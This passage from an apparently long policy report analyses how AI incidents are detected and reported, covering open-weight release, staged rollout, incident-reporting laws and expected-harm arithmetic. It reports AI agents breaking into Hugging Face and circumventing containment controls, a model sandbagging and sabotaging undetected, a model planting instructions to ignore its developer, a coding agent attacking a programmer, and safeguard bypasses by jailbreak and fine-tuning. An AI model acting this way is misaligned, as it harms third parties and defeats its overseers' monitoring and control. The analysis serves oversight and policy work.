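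An early warning is also useless if nobody acts on it, as xAI's delay over Grok showed. The 2025 revision gave safety drills a lower priority because OpenAI preferred to test its safeguards by attacking them continually. These attacks test the monitors well, but a drill can also show whether staff will stop a valuable project when an alarm goes off. OpenAI's staff failed to do so on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

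OpenAI's new monitoring is faster, with a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the activity could continue for about an hour after it is detected. When Claude published its malicious package, 15 systems ran it in less than an hour. The public version of Astra has monitors that can stop a task automatically, which better suits harm that happens this quickly.

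The model itself may be able to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. Other tests found Astra better behaved than its predecessor, so these results show a limit of the monitoring and are not evidence that Astra hides anything in ordinary use. Because of that limit, a period with no detected harm is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than for a model whose reasoning is easier to check.

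Emotional dependence may involve no malicious user to catch, and each conversation may be friendly and enjoyable. OpenAI tests how Astra handles emotional reliance in users under 18, and Astra scored better than its predecessor. But the company built those tests from difficult cases and warns that the scores do not show how often problems occur in normal use. A developer watching for a slow harm needs to measure that frequency repeatedly in the same way, because a small rise may be the only warning.

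## Open-weight release: a decision that cannot be recalled

OpenAI can watch how people use Astra, and block those who misuse it, because the model runs on OpenAI's own computers. A developer gives up both abilities when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then download the model and run it privately. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss. The smaller one is about 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

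Deleting the original file would not affect the copies. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. For one recent Chinese model, this would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China. The developer does not see conversations with the copies, so it learns of misuse only if a victim, an investigator or a researcher traces the harm back to the model. Detection therefore takes longer, and even quick detection may not lead to containment, because the developer cannot switch off the copies.

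The House report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the attacker ran that model privately, DeepSeek could not have seen or stopped the break-ins.

### Two hosted models, withdrawn and restored

A developer keeps much more control over a hosted model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a few security partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

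The government has not published the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal, with the new classifier in place for every user. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

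The withdrawal may have been unnecessary. When Anthropic tested weaker models, all of them could write the same demonstration. But if a developer withdraws a hosted model unnecessarily, its users lose some weeks of access, and the developer can reverse the decision. One of the weaker models was Kimi K2.7, from a series of open-weight models by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the government had considered the same ability too dangerous in Kimi K2.7, no order could have removed the copies.

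### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish it. Developers of open-weight models had often estimated the possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests, but this measures the model as released, which an attacker can change.

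OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release either version.

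The results showed whether the altered model reached OpenAI's threshold for High capability and whether it could do more than existing open models. OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was below that threshold, was a reference point.

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about equal on outside tests | 3 percentage points lower on professional-level exercises |
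| Existing open models | Similar or slightly better on most tests, clearly better on one | Not compared |
| Human experts | Worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Not compared |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in either area, and OpenAI published the weights. The comparison with other open models was cautious in that OpenAI had not given those models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

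The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Developers are trying to remove these weaknesses from all their models, so an attacker might later benefit from methods that nobody designed for hacking.

Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question its authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory errors and a new test with procedures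 not available online. SecureBio also tested the altered model itself.

OpenAI declined a recommendation to give the model several attempts in every test and count the best one. It had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. The reviewers improved the test, but OpenAI still decided how thoroughly to test the model's abilities and whether the result was safe enough.

### What later training may extract

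The test measured what OpenAI could get the model to do in 2025, but people can keep training the same weights for years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so an attacker might have done better even in 2025. Later attackers will also have methods that did not exist then.

Further training can improve an existing model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier model, Kimi K3, much more post-training. The score on the company's test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Moonshot has more expertise than most attackers, but anyone with the resources can try the same with published weights.

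Suppose an altered model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, the developer considers 75 unacceptable, and better training methods add 5 points a year. The model passes before release but reaches the threshold three years later. If the model is hosted, the developer could repeat the test each year and withdraw the model before then. If the weights are public, repeating the test can only warn people about copies already in circulation. An open-weight model should therefore have to pass by a wider margin, large enough to cover improvements in training for as long as people are likely to use it.

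Newer open models will reduce this danger if they are more capable, because attackers will have less reason to improve an old one. But the newer models may be dangerous too.

### Whether only the added harm should count

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that assessors should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already cause. An assessor first specifies the threat and establishes what risk and defences would exist without the model. The assessor then shows what risk the model would add, how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and how uncertain the answer is. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk.

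Comparing a model with those already public is a sensible way to judge a single release. If an attacker can get the same help from a public model, withholding a new one prevents little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier models because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

Each open-weight release raises the baseline for judging the next. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with one DeepSeek model. Two more Chinese open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the assessment, and OpenAI then found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Suppose every developer treats a 5% increase in dangerous ability over the best existing open model as negligible. After 15 such releases, that ability has more than doubled, although no single increase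 looked important, and nobody can recall any of the models. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models.

The baseline rose quickly in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and found its hacking ability similar to that of a Claude model released in February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had reported by September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. These events show that a release judged harmless by comparison with its rivals can still be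 part of a rapid overall increase in risk, although some of the steps were large, so this is not purely a case of small steps adding up.

A marginal-risk assessment of an open model should also compare it mainly with other open models, whose copies nobody can recall either. A hosted model's developer can monitor and withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June, so releasing an open model that merely equals a hosted one makes a reversible risk permanent.

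A fixed baseline would show the accumulated increase. OpenAI already uses one, the tools available in 2021, when it chooses which risks to track. A developer could report both what its model adds to today's open models and what open models together have added since a fixed date. The second figure would not be enough to decide whether one company should release its model, because withholding it prevents little if competitors release theirs. It would be more useful to governments, which can set limits for all developers.

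### Releasing a model in steps

OpenAI faced a milder version of this choice with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. It published a larger version in May and had published all four sizes within nine months of the first release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, reports that the company had found minimal evidence of misuse by the time it published the largest.

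That evidence was reassuring but limited, since OpenAI could not see how people used the versions they downloaded, and a stronger model may make possible uses that a weaker one does not. The delay still had quasi-option value, because OpenAI and its partners could study the smaller versions before the company decided whether to release the largest.

A developer can lose that choice if somebody leaks the weights. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper recommends using the time between stages for monitoring and research, and notes that substantial research on social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.

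Recent delays have been much shorter than GPT-2's. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after its release, so a test that long would not have fitted into either delay. Two weeks might be enough to find an obvious fault like Grok's, but Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into real systems.

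Moonshot also removed hacking-related training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. How much it helps is uncertain. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without that cut. A more thorough removal might have had more effect.

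### What openness offers in return

Some people can use an AI model only if they can run it themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on their phone, without needing a signal. Hospitals may want to keep patients' records on their own computers. Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with encouraging innovation and competition, and with spreading decisions about AI among more people.

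Released weights cannot be recalled, which also protects users from losing a model they rely on. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within three days of its release, whereas a company with its own copy of an open model could have kept working. The people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o could have kept using it if its weights had been public.

Open weights also let outsiders find some faults sooner. A researcher who has the weights can retrain a model, examine its internal workings and repeat another group's tests without asking the developer for permission. Outsiders can test hosted models too, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but only within the access the developer allows.

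Openness can therefore shorten the detection delay for faults in the model while lengthening it for misuse. Releasing a corrected version also works better against faults than against misuse. If researchers find that an open model overstates drug doses, the developer can publish a corrected version, and a pharmacy that hears about it would want to install it. But a criminal who uses the model to break into banks has no reason to switch to a version with better safeguards.

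### Removing a model that companies have adopted

Open models have become good enough for companies to build products on. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the leading American one was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares them with hosted models on a general index of ability. Kimi scored 337, which a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo scored 323, which a hosted model had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, the best hosted model, scored 368. If these lags persist, withholding the weights of a leading model may delay public access to similar abilities by only a few months.

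The House committees' report, which their chairmen published on 20 November 2026, examines how American companies use Chinese open models. Its main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that removing established models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

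They consider models harder to trace than equipment because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. Replacing these adapted versions can take months of work.

The chairmen want the United States to build competing models, which gives them a reason to emphasise the difficulty. A company that knows which model it uses can also replace it without sending engineers to thousands of radio masts. The comparison with Huawei is more convincing for products whose owners don't know which model they contain, since the owners can't start replacing it until they find out.

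One group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". A company that recorded the origin of every model in its products could act within days of a warning, whether the faulty model came from Moonshot or Amazon. Keeping such records from the start would take far less work than reconstructing them after several years of models being copied and renamed.

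## When incident-reporting laws start the clock

A company that knows which AI models its products contain still needs someone to warn it about a problem. Governments have therefore begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities within a fixed time. Each rule has to define an incident and specify which event starts the clock.

### Five sets of rules

California and New York have passed nearly identical laws. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act got its final wording from *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

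The European Union has two sets of incident-reporting rules. Article 73 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements for those models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the voluntary targets OpenAI set itself in September 2026.

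| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What starts the clock | In force on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | The provider becomes aware of the incident | Not in practice: the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest |
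| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, for their most capable models | Much the same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Yes, for signatories |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the incident | Yes |
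| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | No |
| OpenAI's targets | OpenAI | Unexpected or concerning model behaviour | 6 business days if ready to disclose; 12 after a minor investigation; longer for complex cases | Not given in Fried and Sabin's account | Yes, voluntarily |

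Both states define a critical safety incident as any one of four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real, which means that a single incident of certain kinds kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
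- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

A single injury is enough to require an incident report if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and deception can require one even if nobody is injured. News reports often wrongly give 50 casualties as the minimum for any incident report.

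New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won the 72-hour deadline and the wording about reasonable belief.

### The time before discovery

All four laws and codes start the clock based on what the developer knows or believes. None of them limits how long an incident can go unnoticed before then, although that period is often the longest part of the delay.

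Claude's intrusion of January 2026 injured nobody, so it probably would not have been reportable in either state, but it illustrates how little a shorter deadline reduces the total delay when discovery takes months. Anthropic discovered the intrusion 182 to 242 days after it began. A report on the last permitted day would have come 197 to 257 days after onset under California's deadline and 185 to 245 days under New York's. The total delay would have been only about 5% or 6% shorter in New York, although New York allows a fifth of the time that California does.

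When the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer may also benefit from not looking for incidents. Suppose a reportable incident happens once a year, and each report costs the developer $5 million in staff time and lost business. If its monitoring catches 20% of incidents, the expected cost of reporting is $1 million a year. Improving the monitoring to catch 80% raises that to $4 million, plus the price of the better monitoring. Figueroa and colleagues found the same problem with fines. Developers have other reasons to look, since they want working products and a victim may find the incident first, as Hugging Face did. Those reasons are weakest for small harms that no victim is likely to trace back to the model.

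Monitoring duties can limit this problem. In both states, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it identifies critical safety incidents. It must also assess the risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and normally send the state a summary every three months. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework accordingly has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting incidents.

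Neither state sets a minimum standard for that monitoring. A developer could comply by promising to review a random 1% of its test transcripts and then doing so, although a sample that small would probably have missed Claude's intrusions. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which may make a weak plan easier to spot. The EU goes further for high-risk systems. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. The Code of Practice also commits signatories to monitoring after release. In each case, the company still designs the monitoring itself.

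Under New York's reasonable-belief test, a developer with strong evidence of an incident cannot gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. But the clock doesn't start until the developer has learned the facts. One of the failures Wu documented was recorded in a log that nobody read, and a court might have to decide whether a company with such a log had "learned" the facts in it.

The reports may not show how long detection took. Both states require a report to include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but neither requires the date of discovery. Adding that date would take almost no effort and would let regulators compare detection delays between companies, much as Wu recommended. California could include average delays in the anonymised annual summaries that its Office of Emergency Services must produce from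 2027 under the law's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

OpenAI's first disclosures under its own targets show why the date of discovery matters. According to Fried and Sabin, the earliest of the six disclosed incidents happened in October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months. If "observed" means noticed, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice the October incident. That is many times longer than its 12-business-day target for disclosing an incident after a minor investigation.

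### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Once a developer has noticed an incident, the definitions determine whether anyone else hears about it. Gomez and colleagues tested how well such definitions work. They drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, based on AI laws and on older reporting systems in health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. An assessor works through them in order:

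1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing laws exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if no harm has been confirmed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
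5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic, the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containment require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The outcome is to escalate the incident, send an alert so that countries can share information, or discard it. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents on paper. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

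| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok makes sexualised images without consent | Escalate | Severe when judged together |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when judged together |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate | Repeated pattern, several countries, hard to reverse |
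| A network of websites plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Repeated pattern, several countries, hard to reverse |
| A platform for AI agents exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Police stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
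| An army reportedly selects targets with AI | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear chain of causes. They worked less well for Grok's images and for psychological harm. On the written severity scale, both incidents reached level 3 in several categories, but neither reached level 4 in any. The scale has no way to combine categories and doesn't describe lost dignity or emotional dependence well. The assessors escalated both incidents because they judged the combined harm to be severe, but a stricter reader of the same scale might have stopped at level 3.

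In the school shooting case, OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations. If so, the failure was in the response to a danger already detected. A reporting system that records only harm caused by AI would miss this case.

Ten incidents can't show how often the criteria would fail in practice. Even if the criteria had worked perfectly on ten randomly chosen incidents, a true failure rate of up to about 26% would still be plausible. Gomez and colleagues instead picked these ten to cover different kinds of risk. They also judged the results of their own criteria, and acknowledge that other assessors might decide some steps differently. All ten incidents were already public, so the exercise could not test whether anyone would have noticed them. The exercise is more useful for finding gaps in a rule's wording, since one well-chosen case can expose a gap.

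### Four reasons that rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues found four such gaps in existing rules, mainly the EU AI Act and SB 53.

Most reporting duties apply only after someone has been hurt. In California, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until it causes death or injury, and by then nobody can recall the copies. The developer may never learn of the injury, because it happens outside the developer's systems. Hospitals and police might see the injury but would not know about the theft.

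Gomez and colleagues would require a report before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. They base this on the International Health Regulations, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. SB 53 requires this kind of early report only in its clause on deceptive models. The Code of Practice is somewhat better because its five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches covers stolen weights.

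Judged alone, one altered photograph from Grok might rate 2 or 3 on the five-level scale, while millions of them together rate 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up. DORA, the EU's digital resilience rules for finance, requires firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause.

The AI Act counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer cannot apply this threshold until it has listed those laws and worked out what a breach looks like in its own data. California's numerical thresholds are clear but so high that a break-in that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall well below them. DORA sets lower thresholds on several measures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. Its duration threshold means that a small failure can become important if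 it lasts long enough.

Standing conditions, the continuing low-level harms described earlier, have no single event to report. If they trigger escalation just by existing, the alerts never stop and people learn to ignore them, but without that trigger the harm never reaches a regulator.

### Irreversibility as a separate criterion

The seventh criterion treats irreversibility as a separate reason to escalate. The assessor asks whether people can restore each of the four layers described earlier, from containment to the state of society. Gomez and colleagues found similar criteria in health, cybersecurity and finance but none in use for AI. Because their system is for international escalation, the criterion applies only when permanent damage in one country affects another. A national regulator would have to drop that condition to cover permanent harm within its own borders.

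Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, irreversibility narrows the duty to report. The Act's critical-infrastructure category covers only disruptions that are both serious and irreversible. This also makes the two-day deadline hard to apply. If an AI system damages a water company's control software, engineers may need a week to find out whether they can restore it. A provider could wait in good faith for their answer, and the authorities would then learn of the damage after the time when they could have helped most. A duty to report when damage *may* be irreversible would avoid that delay.

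### Monitoring a continuing harm against a tolerance

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose a method banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates when losses exceed a set tolerance. Likewise, an AI developer would report an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm.

This requires three steps. First, developers have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI counts users who show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic has looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million Claude conversations. It found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and saw the rate rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody can add or compare these figures. Second, developers would have to measure continuously, because both companies have so far published only occasional studies. Third, regulators could set tolerances once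 they had enough data to know what was normal.

A tolerance for monthly increases can let a large rise go unreported. Suppose 0.07% of 800 million weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the developer must report any monthly rise of more than 10%. If the rate grows by 3% a month, it never triggers a report, but after a year it has risen by 43%, from 560,000 people a week to about 800,000. Gomez and colleagues would therefore also count sustained increases and the crossing of fixed thresholds. A fixed threshold is also needed because the starting rate may already be too high, and a rule based only on change would not flag it.

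They warn that developers will set their own baselines if nobody else does. They also argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers can see most dangers first but have the least incentive to disclose them.

### The Hugging Face incident under these rules

OpenAI voluntarily announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Booth reports that neither state law required the announcement. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

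In California, the break-in does not meet three of the four definitions because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest. OpenAI acknowledges that its models communicated through unauthorised channels and circumvented the controls meant to keep them off the internet. But a lawyer could dispute whether the models deceived the developer and whether their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have been the first to decide both questions. The EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, though it is less certain to apply because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released.

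OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, the day after discovering it. New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August, so a duty to report would not have made the announcement earlier. Nor would it have shortened the nine days that the discovery took. It would, however, have required OpenAI to disclose its role rather than leaving the choice to the company. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said publicly after the incident that the legislature's original version would have required disclosure. According to Willkie (2025), that version gave developers 72 hours to report each "safety incident".

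OpenAI made that choice differently in another case. Its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, and OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks before the public did, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as misalignment, not as a security incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover these events and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits".

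OpenAI's new targets do cover this kind of behaviour, even when nobody is harmed. One of the six incidents it disclosed in September involved an unreleased model that wrote instructions in its own summaries to ignore messages from its developer. The targets cover more types of incident than either state law. Any employee can now flag a case, and can appeal to senior leaders if they disagree with a decision not to disclose it. But OpenAI makes the final decision on disclosure, and it can delay publication for legal or security reasons.

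### What companies tell investors

Listed companies already have a general duty to tell investors about important events. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether these disclosures include AI incidents. They matched 307 incidents from a public database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months.

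| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely related, and it matched both the technology and the harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. Chincholikar and Chawla read the full filings for 40 of the incidents with no specific mention and found no missed disclosures.

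Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed had legal consequences or visibly affected their accounts, for example by about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 most severe incidents and 4 of the 215 mildest, too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

These results do not show that any company broke the law. Securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. For uncertain events, that depends on probability and magnitude, the same two numbers used in the simple risk score. A harm can be permanent for a thousand users and still too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders, so documents written for investors are a poor substitute for incident reports. The sample also depends on press coverage and leaves out private companies,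 so the share for all AI incidents is unknown.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the American securities regulator define which AI incidents are important enough to disclose. One example is an error that requires widespread remediation for customers. Disclosure would then depend partly on how much repair is needed, which a company may know before it knows the financial cost.

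### The case for high thresholds

Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that the two state laws set the bar so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". There are good reasons not to set it very low. Hochul objected that New York's original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a developer can't tell which incidents it must report, it may report everything to be safe, and its safety staff will spend their time on paperwork. Strauss and colleagues likewise favour clear definitions because such definitions help companies disclose only what matters.

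False alarms could also overwhelm a regulator, which might then take longer to notice a serious incident. Anthropic had to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts to confirm four incidents. Nobody proposes reporting every flag, but a rule that covered any suspicion would come closer to requiring that.

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. For example, Anthropic later revised its first explanation of Claude's intrusions. A company that must explain an incident within 72 hours may blame the wrong cause, and others may then fix the wrong thing. Publishing the details before anyone has repaired the weakness can also help attackers.

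These are stronger arguments against early public explanations than against early notice to a regulator. Both state laws let a developer amend its report later and exempt reports from public-records requests, so a mistaken first report need not mislead the public or damage the company. The first report could give only the known facts, and a later one could explain the cause. International aviation rules go further and require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle, as Gomez and colleagues note. Applying that principle to AI would also weaken developers' incentive not to look for incidents, because they would risk less by finding one. The volume of reports would remain a problem, but a regulator could limit it by accepting related incidents in a single report and reserving the 72-hour deadline for harms that are still spreading or may soon become impossible to repair.

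## Setting release tests and monitoring from the expected delay

Reporting deadlines start only after a developer has noticed a fault. The harm done before then depends largely on choices the developer makes before release, such as how many tests to run and how many people get the model first. A worked example shows how the expected detection delay can guide those choices.

### From clean tests to an alarm

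Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests and sees no failures of a particular kind, such as a dangerous dose of a medicine. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below

3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day, though the real number may be far lower. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard of confidence, under which even a million clean tests leave a failure rate of 5.3 in a million possible.

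Now suppose the rate really is 3 in 100,000, users report 1% of failures, and the third report triggers an alert. On average, there is one report for every 100 failures, so about 300 failures occur before the alert. If the developer then takes three days to stop the model, another 900 occur, for a total of about 1,200.

A developer who starts with 5% of the usual traffic has 15 failures a day instead of 300. The alarm still takes about 300 failures, because it depends on the number of reports, but those failures now take 20 days instead of one. The three-day response adds only 45, for a total of 345. In general, the expected number of failures is

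k/q + λL

Here k is the number of reports needed to raise the alarm, q the share of failures that users report, λ the number of failures per day, and L the number of days from alarm to containment. Starting with fewer users reduces λ and therefore the harm during any fixed delay. It doesn't change k/q, the harm before the alarm, which falls only if detection improves.

| Change to the plan | Failures at full release | Failures at 5% release |
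|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 345 |
| The first report raises the alarm | 1,000 | 145 |
| Users report 5% of failures | 960 | 105 |
| The response takes three hours | 338 | 302 |

At full release, the developer gains most from a faster response, but at 5% release better detection helps more because most of the harm comes before the alarm.

Any other fixed delay belongs in L too. If staff read users' reports once a week, each report waits three and a half days on average. This wait adds about 1,050 failures at full release and 53 at 5% release.

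### How long the first stage must last

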